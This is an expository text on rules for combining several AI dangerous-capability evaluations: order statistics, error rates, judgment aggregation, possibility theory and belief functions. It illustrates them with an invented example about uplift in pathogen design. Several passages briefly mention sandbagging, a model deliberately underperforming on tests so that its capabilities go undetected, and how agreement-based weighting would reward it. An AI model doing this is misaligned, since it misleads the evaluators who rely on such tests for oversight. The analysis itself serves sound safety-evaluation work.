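The mean fails, as the example shows, but the median passes. So does any other order statistic, which is the grade in a fixed position when the grades are sorted, such as the lowest or the second highest.

A developer could defend the codes 0, 1 and 10 by arguing that serious help would cause ten times as much harm as modest help. Taking the mean would then make sense, but the developer would need separate evidence for this numerical estimate of harm.

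### Rules that use only the order

The minimum returns the sources' lowest grade, the maximum returns the highest, and the median returns the middle one. A k-of-n rule returns the highest grade that at least k of the n sources assign or exceed. The other three rules are special cases of it. With three sources, k = 1 gives the maximum, k = 2 the median and k = 3 the minimum.

| Rule | Combined grade in the example | Threshold crossed? |
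|---|---|---|
| Minimum (3 of 3) | none | no |
| Median (2 of 3) | modest | no |
| Maximum (1 of 3) | serious | yes |

*Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) includes a theorem that a rule must be an order statistic if it treats all sources alike, never lowers the result when a source raises its grade, and passes the recoding test. A developer who accepts these conditions only has to choose k.

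With an even number of sources, there are two middle grades. If a fourth evaluation in the example reported serious help, they would be modest and serious. The developer can't average them, so it has to decide beforehand whether to use the lower or the higher. In this case, that decision determines whether the model counts as having crossed the threshold.

A developer who trusts some sources more than others can combine the minimum and maximum. One such rule, max(C, min(A, B)), gives at least the red team's grade, C, and gives a higher grade only if the benchmark and the trial both do. In the example, min(A, B) is none, so the result is C's grade of modest.

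The weighted maximum is a more general way to treat sources differently:

combined grade = max over i of min(wᵢ, gᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the grade from source i, and wᵢ is the source's weight, which is the highest grade it can give the combined result. Suppose B and C have the top weight, extreme, while A has a weight of modest because some of its questions may have leaked into the training data. A's grade of serious then counts only as modest, and the combined grade is modest. If A's weight were serious, the combined grade would be serious and the model would cross the threshold.

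The formula compares weights with grades, so both must be on the same scale. A developer that has rated A's reliability "medium" must decide whether that corresponds to "modest" or "serious" before using the rule, and in the example this choice determines the verdict. Asking directly what level of help A could establish on its own is clearer. The unweighted rules also need a common scale, because a maximum means little if "serious" refers to different amounts of help in the benchmark and the red team's results.

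Dubois, Grabisch and colleagues (1999), in *Assessing the value of a candidate*, met another problem when they used a weighted maximum to merge four directors' opinions of a job applicant. The employer did not fully trust any director on three of the six criteria, so the merged opinion on those criteria could not reach the top of the scale. They fixed this by treating the scale's steps as equal, which they call a questionable assumption. For the same reason, at least one evaluation source needs a weight of extreme. Otherwise the rule could never return extreme, even if all three sources reported it.

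### False alarms and missed dangers

The maximum seems the cautious choice, but its errors grow with the number of tests. Call it a false alarm when an evaluation reports that a model has crossed the threshold and it has not. If each of n independent tests has a false-alarm rate of f, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, ten independent tests will give at least one false alarm 40% of the time, and twenty will do so 64% of the time. A developer that adds evaluations each year and acts on any alarm therefore makes its standard stricter without deciding to. To keep the overall rate at 5% with ten tests, each test would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%, and lowering the rate that far would usually make the test miss dangerous models more often.

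Requiring every test to agree instead raises the chance of missing a dangerous model. If each test independently detects a dangerous model with probability s, all n detect it with probability sⁿ. The table uses s = 80%, which is invented, like the 5%.

| Number of independent tests | False alarms if any alarm counts | Dangerous models detected if all tests must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% |
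| 3 | 14% | 51% |
| 10 | 40% | 11% |
| 20 | 64% | 1% |

An intermediate rule can detect more dangerous models than a single test while giving fewer false alarms. With the same figures, requiring two of three tests to agree detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 0.7% of the others.

Doctors face the same choice when they combine diagnostic tests. For two tests, there are 16 ways to turn the four possible pairs of results into a single diagnosis. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou explain in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (2025) that only a few are efficient, meaning that no alternative reduces one kind of error without increasing the other. If each test is better than chance, the efficient options are to act on a positive result from either test, to require positive results from both, or to use one test alone.

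*Evaluation of the performance of rapid diagnostic tests in point-of-care conditions* reports the accuracy of pairs of rapid tests for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, in pregnant women in Colombia. When one positive result was enough for a diagnosis, the pairs detected 92.4% to 98.7% of infections and cleared 97.5% to 99.6% of uninfected women. When both tests had to be positive, the pairs detected 86.1% to 96.2% of infections and cleared 99.7% to 100% of uninfected women. The researchers could measure these rates because they had a reference diagnosis for each woman. Capability evaluators rarely know whether a model would really have helped an attacker, so they have to guess the error rates of their evaluations.

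The calculations also assume that the tests err independently. Böttcher and colleagues say that medical researchers often make this assumption because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers don't usually report how their tests depend on each other. Without this assumption, the calculations can give only upper and lower limits for the combined rates. If one alarm is enough to flag a model, ten tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate could together give a false alarm anywhere from 5% of the time, if their errors always coincide, to 50%, if they never do. If three tests that each detect 80% of dangerous models must all agree, together they will detect between 40% and 80%.

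Combining tests helps less when their errors overlap. *Evaluation of the comparative accuracy of the complement fixation test*, a study of tests for glanders, a disease of horses, notes that positive dependence between tests reduces the gain in detection when one positive result is enough, and the gain in avoiding false alarms when both must be positive. Sandbagging is one cause of such dependence in AI evaluations, and a model that deliberately underperforms on every test can go undetected even under a rule that acts on any alarm.

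Benchmarks are also more likely to produce false alarms than demonstrations in which the model completes a dangerous task, because shortcuts or leaked questions can raise a benchmark score. It therefore makes sense to accept one well-documented demonstration as sufficient evidence, but to require agreement among indirect measures such as benchmark scores.

Running tests one after another saves money without changing these error rates. If any alarm counts, the developer can stop at the first alarm, and if all tests must agree, it can stop at the first test that finds no danger. A developer could therefore start with a cheap benchmark and run an expensive trial only if the result is still undecided. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes another option, "believe the extreme", in which the second test is used only if the first is indeterminate. An AI model with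 a borderline benchmark score would then go on to a trial, while a clearly high or low score would be accepted without one. This avoids the most trials, but a clearly low score could be wrong because the evaluators failed to elicit the model's full capabilities.

### When the threshold requires two steps

In the earlier example, a model crosses the threshold only if it can help both to design a pathogen and to produce it. Three assessors vote on whether the model can help with each step, and each judges the threshold crossed only if they vote yes on both.

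| | Helps with design | Helps with production | Threshold crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Assessor 2 | yes | no | no |
| Assessor 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A majority accepts each step, but only one assessor accepts both. The majority verdicts are therefore inconsistent with each other, even though each assessor's own verdicts are consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces the modern study of this problem to Kornhauser and Sager, who described it in courts. In their example, a defendant is liable only if a contract forbade an action and the defendant did it. A majority of judges can find that each condition was met while a majority also finds the defendant not liable. The philosopher Philip Pettit later called the general problem the discursive dilemma.

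The developer can take a majority vote on each step and derive the conclusion from the results (the premise-based procedure), or take a majority vote on the conclusion alone (the conclusion-based procedure). In the table, the model crosses the threshold under the premise-based procedure but not under the conclusion-based one.

The two procedures have different error rates. Suppose each assessor judges each step correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. If the model can help with both steps, the premise-based procedure correctly reports a crossed threshold about 80% of the time, and the conclusion-based procedure about 70%. If the model can help with only one step, the premise-based procedure wrongly reports a crossed threshold about 9% of the time, and the conclusion-based procedure about 7%. The premise-based procedure is therefore better at finding dangerous models but gives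 slightly more false alarms. It also shows which step the assessors disagree about, so the developer knows what to test next.

With more than two grades, the gap can be wider. Suppose three assessors each grade two steps. The first grades both steps serious, the second grades them serious and none, and the third grades them none and serious. The median for each step is serious, so the lower of the two medians is also serious. If we instead take each assessor's lower grade first, we get serious, none and none, and the median is none.

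This happens because the calculation involves two different operations. Dubois and colleagues distinguish merging opinions about the same thing, which aims to find its true value, from combining several criteria into an overall assessment. The median suits the first task if the assessors disagree because of error, and the minimum suits the second if every step is necessary. But the order in which a developer applies the two can change the result. Using the minimum for both tasks makes the order irrelevant, because the result is always the lowest of all the grades, but it also lets one sceptical assessor keep the model below the threshold.

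No voting rule avoids the dilemma entirely. Dietrich and List proved an impossibility theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out for questions that are logically connected in ways such as this one. It imposes four conditions on a rule:

- It accepts any combination of votes in which each assessor is consistent.
- It always gives a complete and consistent set of answers.
- It decides each question using only the votes on that question.
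- It keeps any answer on which all the assessors agree.

The only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, which always adopt the answers of one particular assessor. The premise-based procedure avoids dictatorship by dropping the third condition, since it ignores the votes on the conclusion. Another option is to allow incomplete answers. The panel could then report that a majority accepts each step but that it has reached no verdict on the two together. That describes the votes accurately, but the developer still has to decide which safeguards to use.

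Reporting the steps separately, as Jin and colleagues do with the stages of misuse, at least makes this choice visible. A panel could publish its grades for design and production next to the overall verdict, so readers could apply the other procedure themselves.

### What grades gain and lose

The main argument for ordinal rules is that they don't imply more precision than the evidence supports. Ziosi and colleagues note that numerical risk scores are easier to compare and combine, but can hide uncertainty and look more exact than they are. Ordinal rules are also easy to explain. The maximum, median and minimum always return a grade that at least one source reported, so a reader can find and examine an evaluation behind the result.

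Order statistics can also prevent a developer from offsetting one severe finding with many mild ones. Suppose one of a model's ten evaluations finds extreme help and the others find none. If grades are coded from 0 for none to 3 for extreme, the model's mean is 0.3, below the mean of 1 for a model graded modest on all ten. The maximum ranks the first model as more dangerous. This protection depends on which order statistic is used, because the first model's median is none.

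Letting strong scores offset weak ones can change the overall result. In *Assessing the value of a candidate*, Dubois and colleagues assessed the same data on a job applicant with a numerical method that allowed offsetting and an ordinal method based on the minimum. The numerical method gave an expected score of 4.61 out of 5, while the ordinal method ruled out a 5 and left everything from 2 to 4 fully possible. Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference to offsetting, but the two methods also interpreted the importance of criteria differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of offsetting.

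The drawback is that grades leave out the strength of the evidence. If A had reported extreme help instead of serious, the median in the example would still be modest. Separate pieces of evidence also can't reinforce each other. If three independent evaluations each find modest help but come close to finding serious help, every k-of-n rule still gives a combined grade of modest. A Bayesian calculation could give serious help a higher probability than any of the three evaluations did alone.

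Coarse categories cause further problems, which critics have studied most closely in risk matrices. A risk matrix, one of the formats the EU's Code of Practice accepts, is a table that converts grades for how often something happens and how severe it is into a priority such as low, medium or high. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) similarly scores AI benchmarks by grading the likelihood and severity of the ways they can mislead, using severity levels adapted from the US Department of Defense. It starts from a worst-case likelihood and lowers it when a benchmark's authors have taken precautions.

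Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). They can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. Krisper illustrates this with an example he credits to Cox and a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent. The standard rates the first leak as a medium risk, because each spill is negligible, and the second as high. But the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

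Risk matrices can rank hazards worse than chance would when frequent events tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, that risk is their product, and that a matrix rates a hazard as low if both are below 0.5 and as medium if only one is. A hazard with a frequency and severity of 0.45 has a risk of about 0.20 and is rated low. One with a frequency of 0.85 and a severity of 0.05 has a risk of about 0.04 and is rated medium. If the two values always add up to 0.9, every hazard rated low has a higher risk than every hazard rated medium. Misuse of AI may well follow this pattern, ranging from common scams to rare catastrophes.

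Vague boundaries between grades are another problem. Krisper discusses a car safety standard that separates situations most drivers meet "a few times a year" from those an average driver meets "once a month or more often", but does not define the boundary between them. In borderline cases, a one-step change in score can halve the effort needed to develop a product. Capability thresholds that depend on whether a model can "significantly help" are similarly open to dispute.

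Only some of this criticism applies to a developer who takes the median or maximum of several capability grades. The fuel example goes wrong because the matrix combines two different scales into one, whereas a k-of-n rule combines grades on a single scale. Coarse categories and vague boundaries are a problem for both. Krisper concludes that organisations should replace risk matrices with fully quantitative methods that use ranges and probability distributions instead of grades. That is convincing for fuel leaks, where someone can measure the rate of loss. But for a capability that nobody has yet used in an attack, the numbers would often come from the same assessors who supplied the grades. Cox more modestly recommends that people use matrices cautiously and explain the judgements built into them.

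## Combining results with possibility theory

Possibility theory requires more information from an assessor than a grade but less than a probability distribution. Each source rates every level of help from 0 (ruled out) to 1 (fully possible), and the only constraint is that at least one level must get 1.

The economist G. L. S. Shackle worked with a similar idea in the 1950s. He described expectations by how much each outcome would surprise a person, and this degree of surprise amounts to one minus the outcome's possibility. Lotfi Zadeh, who had earlier developed the theory of fuzzy sets (sets that things can belong to partly), introduced possibility theory under that name in 1978. He wanted to represent vague statements such as "John is tall", which leaves some heights fully possible and others less so. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade have since developed much of the theory, including several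 rules for combining sources.

### Possibility and necessity

An event such as "the model has crossed the threshold" covers several levels of help. Its possibility, Π, is that of its most possible level. Its necessity, N, is one minus the possibility of the opposite event:

Π(E) = the largest π(x) among the levels x in E

N(E) = 1 − Π(not E)

In the invented example, the benchmark (A) gives possibilities of 0.2 for no help, 0.7 for modest help, 1 for serious help and 0.5 for extreme help. Crossing the threshold means serious or extreme help, so its possibility is the higher of those two values, 1. Its necessity is 1 minus the highest possibility below the threshold, 0.7, which gives 0.3. The novice trial (B) gives 1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 for the same levels, so crossing has a possibility of 0.3 and a necessity of 0. The red team (C) gives 0.5, 1, 0.8 and 0.4, so crossing has a possibility of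 0.8 and a necessity of 0.

An event's necessity can be above 0 only if its possibility is 1. B and C both give a possibility of 1 to a level below the threshold, so for both, the necessity that the model has crossed it is 0. For B, the necessity that the model has not crossed it is 0.7. An assessor who knew nothing would give every level a possibility of 1, so crossing would have a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0. The two numbers let a developer distinguish this ignorance from evidence against the capability.

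### What a degree can mean

C's red team assigns a possibility of 0.4 to extreme help. Dubois and Prade describe several ways to interpret such a number. The least demanding interpretation uses only the order of the possibility degrees, so a developer can take their minimums and maximums but can't multiply or divide them.

Possibility degrees can also summarise how certain an assessor is that the true answer lies in each of a series of widening sets, like those behind C's row. If the sets are ranges of a measured quantity, such as an uplift ratio, they form nested confidence intervals.

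On a third reading, possibility is an upper bound on probability and necessity is a lower bound, so C's 0.4 means a chance of at most 40%. A puts the chance of crossing at 30% or more, and B puts it at 30% or less. If both are right about the same probability, it is exactly 30%. If A had rated modest help at 0.6 instead of 0.7, its lower bound would have been 40%, and no probability could satisfy both bounds. Assessors who give rough, rounded numbers don't intend that much precision. The usual combination rules instead start from a judgement about which sources to believe.

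### Rules and what they assume about the sources

According to *Possibility theory in information fusion*, the choice of combination rule depends on whether all the sources are reliable, and analysing the conflict between them can guide that choice. Delmotte (2000) sets out the main options in *Un nouvel opérateur de fusion adaptatif*.

If every source is reliable, a level's degree of possibility cannot exceed the lowest degree any source assigns it, so the developer takes the minimum of the degrees for each level. The largest of these minimums is the height, h, which equals 1 only if every source assigns a degree of 1 to the same level. The conflict is measured by 1 − h. The developer normally divides every minimum by h so that the largest becomes 1.

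If at least one source is reliable but nobody knows which, the developer takes the maximum degree for each level. This keeps everything that any source allows, so the result is much less precise. In the intermediate case, the developer believes that j of the n sources are reliable but doesn't know which ones. It then takes the minimum within each group of j sources and the maximum across the groups, which gives each level its j-th highest degree.

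The product suits sources that are reliable and independent. Separate doubts then reinforce each other, so a level that two sources each rate at 0.5 gets 0.25 before rescaling. If the two sources relied on the same evidence, the product counts one doubt twice. Unlike the product, the minimum is idempotent, meaning that combining a statement with a copy of itself changes nothing. Destercke and Dubois explain in *Idempotent merging of Belief Functions* that people who know little about the dependence between sources usually require this property.

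Dubois and Prade's adaptive rule moves between the minimum and the maximum as the conflict changes:

π(x) = max( min(x) / h, min( max(x), 1 − h ) )

Here min(x) and max(x) are the lowest and highest degrees that the sources give to level x. Without conflict, h is 1 and the rule reduces to the minimum. As h falls, 1 − h rises and the maximum has more influence on the result. A fuller version for many sources first estimates how many are reliable. The upper estimate is the size of the largest group of sources with a height above 0, and the lower estimate is the size of the largest group with a height of 1. In the example, the estimates are three and one, and the fuller version gives the same answer as the formula.

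### The invented example

The minimums across the three sources are 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The largest is h, so h is 0.7 and the conflict, 1 − h, is 0.3. The table shows the results after any rescaling.

| Rule | None | Modest | Serious | Extreme | Possibility of crossing | Necessity of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.29 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Product | 0.18 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0 |
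| Adaptive rule | 0.3 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Two of three reliable | 0.63 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Modest help is fully possible under every rule, so no rule gives any certainty that the model has crossed the threshold. The necessity that it has not crossed is 0.57 under the minimum, the product and the adaptive rule. It is 0 under the other two, so they support neither conclusion. A developer who trusts all three sources therefore has some reason to think the model is below the threshold, but a developer who suspects that one source is wrong, without knowing which, has no such reason.

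Modest help has the highest possibility under the minimum rule because A and B, which disagree most, both gave it fairly high possibilities, 0.7 and 0.8. The adaptive rule gives almost the same result here, raising only the possibilities of no help and extreme help, each from 0.29 to 0.3. If a possibility is read as an upper bound on probability, 0.43 is compatible with all three probabilities that pooling gave earlier (35%, 25% and 11%).

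### Strong conflict

Dividing by h can make the result more alarming when a sceptic becomes more certain. Suppose B had been more confident that the model gives no help and had rated modest help at 0.3 instead of 0.8. The minimums would be 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. After rescaling, serious help would be fully possible, and the possibility of crossing would rise from 0.43 to 1. The rise is defensible, because the sources would contradict each other more and the developer should be less sure of the answer. But few assessors would expect it, so a developer should show them such cases before they assign degrees of possibility.

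The calculation also becomes unstable as h approaches zero. For example, if "crossed" and "not crossed" are the only outcomes, one assessor might give them possibilities of 1 and 0.01, and another 0.02 and 1. The rescaled minimum makes "crossed" fully possible and "not crossed" half as possible. If the first assessor had given "not crossed" 0.04 instead of 0.01, the two results would swap. With the adaptive rule, both outcomes have a possibility of at least 0.96 in either case, so the result is close to ignorance and barely changes. At h = 0, when the sources agree on nothing, neither formula is defined. Delmotte describes a repair that sets a floor under h, but the result then depends heavily on where the developer sets the floor.

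Ronald Yager proposed adding 1 − h to every minimum instead of dividing by h, which treats conflict as ignorance. In the original example this gives 0.5, 1, 0.6 and 0.5, so crossing has a possibility of 0.6. One drawback, as Delmotte points out, is that the rule assigns some possibility to outcomes that every source had ruled out.

*Distributed Possibilistic Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Lawry, Crosscombe and Harvey, 2020) tested a family of rules of this kind in simulations where a hundred robots tried to find the best of five options. At each step, two robots combined their beliefs, and each robot had a 5% chance of obtaining direct evidence about an option. With noise-free evidence, the group became certain of the right answer, while robots that learned only from their own evidence had not fully converged after 1,500 steps. Combining beliefs also made the group more robust to noisy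 evidence, which Lawry and colleagues attribute partly to the way the rule handles inconsistency. These findings may not carry over to capability evaluations, because the simulated errors were random and new evidence kept arriving, whereas evaluations produce only a handful of results, whose errors may all be in the same direction.

### Sources of unequal reliability

The rules so far treat all sources alike. A developer who doubts B can first discount it by raising its low degrees, as described earlier. With a reliability of 0.5, B's degrees become 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and the possibility of crossing the threshold under the rescaled minimum rises from 0.43 to 0.71. If B's reliability falls below 0.3, serious help replaces modest help as the most possible level. Without B, crossing has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0.125. In this example, the case against a crossed threshold therefore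 depends almost entirely on how much the developer trusts B, a small trial.

Delmotte illustrates the difficulty of judging reliability with an investigating magistrate. A police officer whom the magistrate trusts completely accuses a known criminal, but 50 people with long criminal records confirm the man's alibi. Should the magistrate still believe the officer if the 50 become 3,000? A full system would have to weigh the officer's reliability, which comes from who he is, against the alibi's credibility, which comes only from the number of people who agree on it.

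It is risky to judge the reliability of capability evaluations by how well they agree. One simple measure of agreement adds up the heights of a source's combinations with each of the other sources. The height is 0.7 for A and B, and 0.8 for C with either of them, so C scores 1.6 and A and B score 1.5 each. If a model deliberately underperformed in several tests, those tests would agree closely and gain weight, while a test that revealed the capability would lose weight.

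### The case from reliability engineering

Reliability engineers often ask experts to estimate quantities that can't be measured directly, such as the failure rate of a component. In *Elicitation, assessment, and pooling of expert judgments using possibility theory*, Sandri, Dubois and Kalfsbeek (1995) argue that a subjective probability distribution contains more information than most people can supply, because their knowledge is incomplete and imprecise. They recommend possibility distributions as a weaker substitute. They also argue that probability theory offers too few ways of pooling opinions, and present several possibilistic ones, each with its own assumptions about the experts.

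Sandri and colleagues assess experts on calibration by degrees of possibility, and on precision by the size of the set of values an expert leaves open. In a simple version, an expert is well calibrated if the true value gets a high degree, and precise if the degrees add up to a small total. If the model in the example turned out to give serious help, A would score 1 for calibration, C 0.8 and B 0.3. Their totals are 2.4, 2.7 and 2.3, so they are about equally precise. An expert who gave every level a degree of 1 would have perfect calibration but the worst possible total, 4. Engineers can eventually count failures to find out who was right, but capability assessors would need seed questions, as in Cooke's model.

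Dubois and Prade, in *La fusion d'informations imprécises*, object to averaging experts' probabilities. If one expert thinks a quantity is large and another thinks it is small, the averaged distribution, or linear pool, has an expected value in the middle, which both experts reject. They would rather report that the quantity is either large or small. This objection applies more to the expected value than to the pool, which still puts its weight at the two ends. Their other objection is that averaging makes sense if the reports are repeated draws from a single random source. This is harder to answer, because a benchmark, a trial and a red team don't fit that description.

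### One set of grades under two theories

Dubois and colleagues assessed a job applicant with two methods, a numerical one based on belief functions and an ordinal one based on possibility theory. The methods produced different overall scores and handled a sharp conflict between directors differently. On creativity, one of the two most important criteria, the marketing director gave the applicant 5 and the human resources director gave 1. Both were fully confident, though the employer trusted the marketing director somewhat more.

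Because the directors' opinions contradicted each other, the possibilistic method merged them with a weighted maximum. A creativity score of 5 remained fully possible, and a score of 1 received the second-highest of four degrees of possibility. The weakest important criterion then limited the overall score, so an overall score of 1 was possible to the same degree.

The belief-function method discounted the marketing director's opinion by about 13% and the human resources director's by about 21%. It combined them with Dempster's rule, which multiplies support and removes contradictions, and then combined the criteria with the same rule. The final support was 0.34 for a score of 4, 0.58 for 5 and 0.08 for either, so the human resources director's warning was no longer visible in the result.

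A developer would not want to lose a single severe finding in this way. But Dubois and colleagues don't blame the theories. The possibility-theory method could have used a median, which lets strong criteria offset weak ones, and belief functions have more cautious rules than Dempster's.

The possibilistic method preserved the warning but gave a vague answer, partly because the merged opinions contained no information about the applicant's decision-making and the method kept that ignorance in its result. But it needed fewer invented numbers. The directors had stated their confidence only as ranks, which the belief-function method turned into discounts using a formula whose constants Dubois and colleagues chose for the example.

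### Where the numbers could come from

Critics of possibility theory ask how an assessor should arrive at a possibility of 0.4 rather than 0.5. In *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory*, Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001) propose two practical definitions of numerical possibility, conceding that it had lacked the range of definitions available for probability, which people can measure through bets.

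One method starts from the odds at which an assessor would bet. Even odds may reflect knowledge that the chances are equal, or no knowledge of them. To avoid assuming more knowledge than the bets reveal, the method uses the least informative statement of belief that would produce those bets, which is a possibility distribution. To find the degree of possibility for a level, the developer compares that level's probability with the probability of every level, including itself, takes the smaller value in each pair and adds these values up. C's probability for extreme help is 10%, the lowest of the four, so the degree is 4 × 0.10 = 0.4. C's full row would be 0.7, 1, 0.9 and 0.4, which is close to the degrees in the example.

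The other definition is for data from a repeated process, such as a histogram. It uses the most informative possibility distribution that covers the observed probabilities. Each level's degree is its own probability plus the probabilities of all less likely levels. With C's probabilities, this gives 0.3, 1, 0.6 and 0.1.

A 10% chance of extreme help can therefore become a possibility of 0.4 or of 0.1. If the developer converts all three assessors' probabilities and takes the rescaled minimum, the possibility of crossing is 0.2 with the betting definition and 0.125 with the histogram definition, compared with 0.43 in the example. Both definitions are coherent, but all the assessors must use the same one. Readers can't compare possibilities from different reports without knowing how the assessors obtained them.

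Degrees of possibility can also come from a record of past errors. In *SPOCC*, Albardan, Klein and Colot (2019) combine the predictions of several classifiers, programs that assign items to categories. They build each possibility distribution from the mistakes a classifier made on test items with known answers. Their method is designed to ignore a classifier that does no better than guessing, correct one that is usually wrong, and give no extra weight to copies of a classifier. They prove these properties hold, in some cases only as the number of test items grows very large. The method requires test items with known answers, which capability evaluators do not have.

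### Degrees that can be checked

Statisticians can guarantee how often a degree of possibility will be misleading for some kinds of data. Martin (2025) reviews a two-step method for doing this in *Possibilistic inferential models*. The analyst first ranks every possible value of an unknown quantity by how well it fits the data. Each value's degree of possibility is then the probability that, if it were the true value, new data would fit it no better than the actual data do.

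Suppose a model solves 3 out of 10 tasks, and the developer asks how possible it is that its true success rate is 50%. A model with that rate would solve 5 tasks on average, and it would get a result at least as far from 5 as the observed 3 (3 or fewer, or 7 or more) about 34% of the time. The degree of possibility of a 50% success rate is therefore 0.34.

The method guarantees that the true value gets a degree of possibility of α or less at most a fraction α of the time. Over many tests, for example, the true success rate will get a degree of 0.1 or less in no more than one test in ten. The values with a degree of at least 0.05 form a 95% confidence interval. Martin acknowledges that an analyst could meet this guarantee by calling every value fully possible. A useful method must also narrow the range as much as the data allow.

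The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues provides an example of such degrees of possibility. Its main result was a ratio of 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the uncertainty in the logarithm of this ratio roughly follows a normal curve, the possibility of no effect is about 0.70 and the possibility of a doubling is about 0.13. The approximation is crude because the trial had only nine successes in total, but anyone can recalculate these degrees from the data, unlike the 0.4 assigned by an expert.

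The guarantee holds only if the statistical model is right. It doesn't cover the possibility that an AI model held back or that the participants differ from real attackers. The method also can't produce a degree for a red team's written judgement, because the errors in such a judgement have no known distribution. In the invented example, the method could describe A's benchmark score and the success rates in B, but someone would still have to translate both into levels of help.

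Combining several calibrated results can also break the guarantee, as Cella (2026) explains in *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion*. If three independent sources each give the true value a degree of 0.1 or less 10% of the time, at least one of them will do so 27% of the time. Taking the minimum therefore gives the true value a low degree more often than any single source does, and rescaling doesn't reliably fix this. False alarms accumulate in a similar way when a developer acts on any positive test.

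Cella's remedy is to correct the combined degrees before rescaling them. For K independent sources with a minimum of m, the corrected degree is

1 − (1 − m)^K

If the dependence could take any form, the correction multiplies m by K and caps the result at 1. If we treat the degrees in the invented example as calibrated, the first correction raises the possibility of crossing from 0.43 to 0.68, and the second raises it to 0.9. A developer who knew nothing about how the three sources are related could learn almost nothing from their minimum.

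The minimum is considered cautious because it avoids counting copies of the same source twice. It does not compensate for the chance that at least one source is wrong, which grows as more distinct sources are combined.

The product has a worse problem because, as Cella proves, no fixed multiplier can restore its guarantee when the dependence between sources is unknown. For example, if three sources are copies, their product is 0.001 or less whenever each gives 0.1 or less, which can happen 10% of the time. More complicated corrections work, such as taking the K-th root of the product of K sources and multiplying it by K.

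### Giving up additivity

Probability theory adds the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes to get the probability that one of them occurs, whereas possibility theory takes the largest of their degrees of possibility. Martin's main argument for giving up addition is the false confidence theorem, which Balch and colleagues proved in 2019. It applies to any method that converts data into a probability distribution over a continuous unknown quantity when no real prior information exists. For any such method, any probability threshold below 1 and any frequency below 100%, there is a false claim that the method will rate above the threshold at least that often.

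Martin gives the example of fitting a straight line to 25 noisy points. The true line crosses zero at −3, so the claim that it crosses to the right of −1 is false. Across 1,000 simulated data sets, a standard Bayesian analysis often gave this false claim a high probability. With the possibilistic method, someone who accepts a claim only when its necessity exceeds 0.95 will accept a given false claim at most 5% of the time.

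The theorem gives only limited support for using possibility theory in capability evaluation. It proves that misleading claims exist, but not that "this model has crossed the threshold" is one of them. It also does not directly apply when help is divided into four separate levels. A Bayesian with real prior information can also object that the theorem's starting point is artificial. Martin reports a conjecture that false confidence tends to arise with non-linear functions of the unknown quantities, such as the ratio that determines where the line crosses zero. Uplift is also a ratio, so a developer who relies on a Bayesian estimate from a small trial has reason to check by simulation how often it would be misleading.

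A stronger argument for possibility theory is that it represents ignorance in the same way however the developer divides the scale, whereas an even spread of probabilities depends on the division. In the example, the rescaled minimum also stays at 0.43 if the developer merges the four levels into "crossed" and "not crossed" before combining the results, while the product falls from 0.43 to 0.34. In other cases, merging levels first can change the minimum too.

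A drawback of possibility theory is that it doesn't account for how risks accumulate. If an attacker could cause harm in ten different ways, each with a possibility of 0.3, the possibility of harm from at least one of them is still 0.3. If the ten ways were independent and each had a 30% probability of success, the probability that at least one would work would be 97%. A developer who uses possibilities to judge a capability therefore needs another method to add up the risks from the different ways people could misuse it.

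## Belief functions and the treatment of conflict

Possibility theory cannot represent evidence on both sides of a question. If an event has a necessity above 0, the opposite event must have a necessity of 0. But A's assessor in the invented example has evidence on both sides, and gives 0.5 of the support to "crossed" and 0.1 to "not crossed", leaving 0.4 uncommitted. Belief functions can represent this view. The statistician Arthur Dempster laid their foundations in 1967, and in 1976 Glenn Shafer developed Dempster's work into a general theory of evidence, usually called Dempster-Shafer theory.

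### Mass, belief and plausibility

Each source divides one unit of support among non-empty sets of outcomes. The share it gives to a set S is the mass m(S). Mass on "serious or extreme" supports the claim that the true level is one of those two, without favouring either. Mass on the set of all outcomes represents ignorance.

An event's belief is the support that implies it, and its plausibility is the support that does not contradict it:

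Bel(E) = the sum of m(S) over all sets S that lie within E

Pl(E) = the sum of m(S) over all sets S that overlap E

Plausibility also equals one minus the belief in the opposite event. For A, the belief that the threshold has been crossed is 0.5 and the plausibility is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. For B, they are 0 and 0.4.

Lohn uses a courtroom example to explain where such numbers could come from. Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. If she is reliable, he is guilty, but if she isn't, the jury learns nothing from her accusation. The jury should therefore put a mass of 0.8 on Mustard's guilt and 0.2 on ignorance, and the 0.2 is not evidence of his innocence. Denœux (2020) mentions a more general comparison, with a randomly coded message whose meaning depends on chance. In both cases, the probabilities describe the source of the evidence rather than the question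 it bears on.

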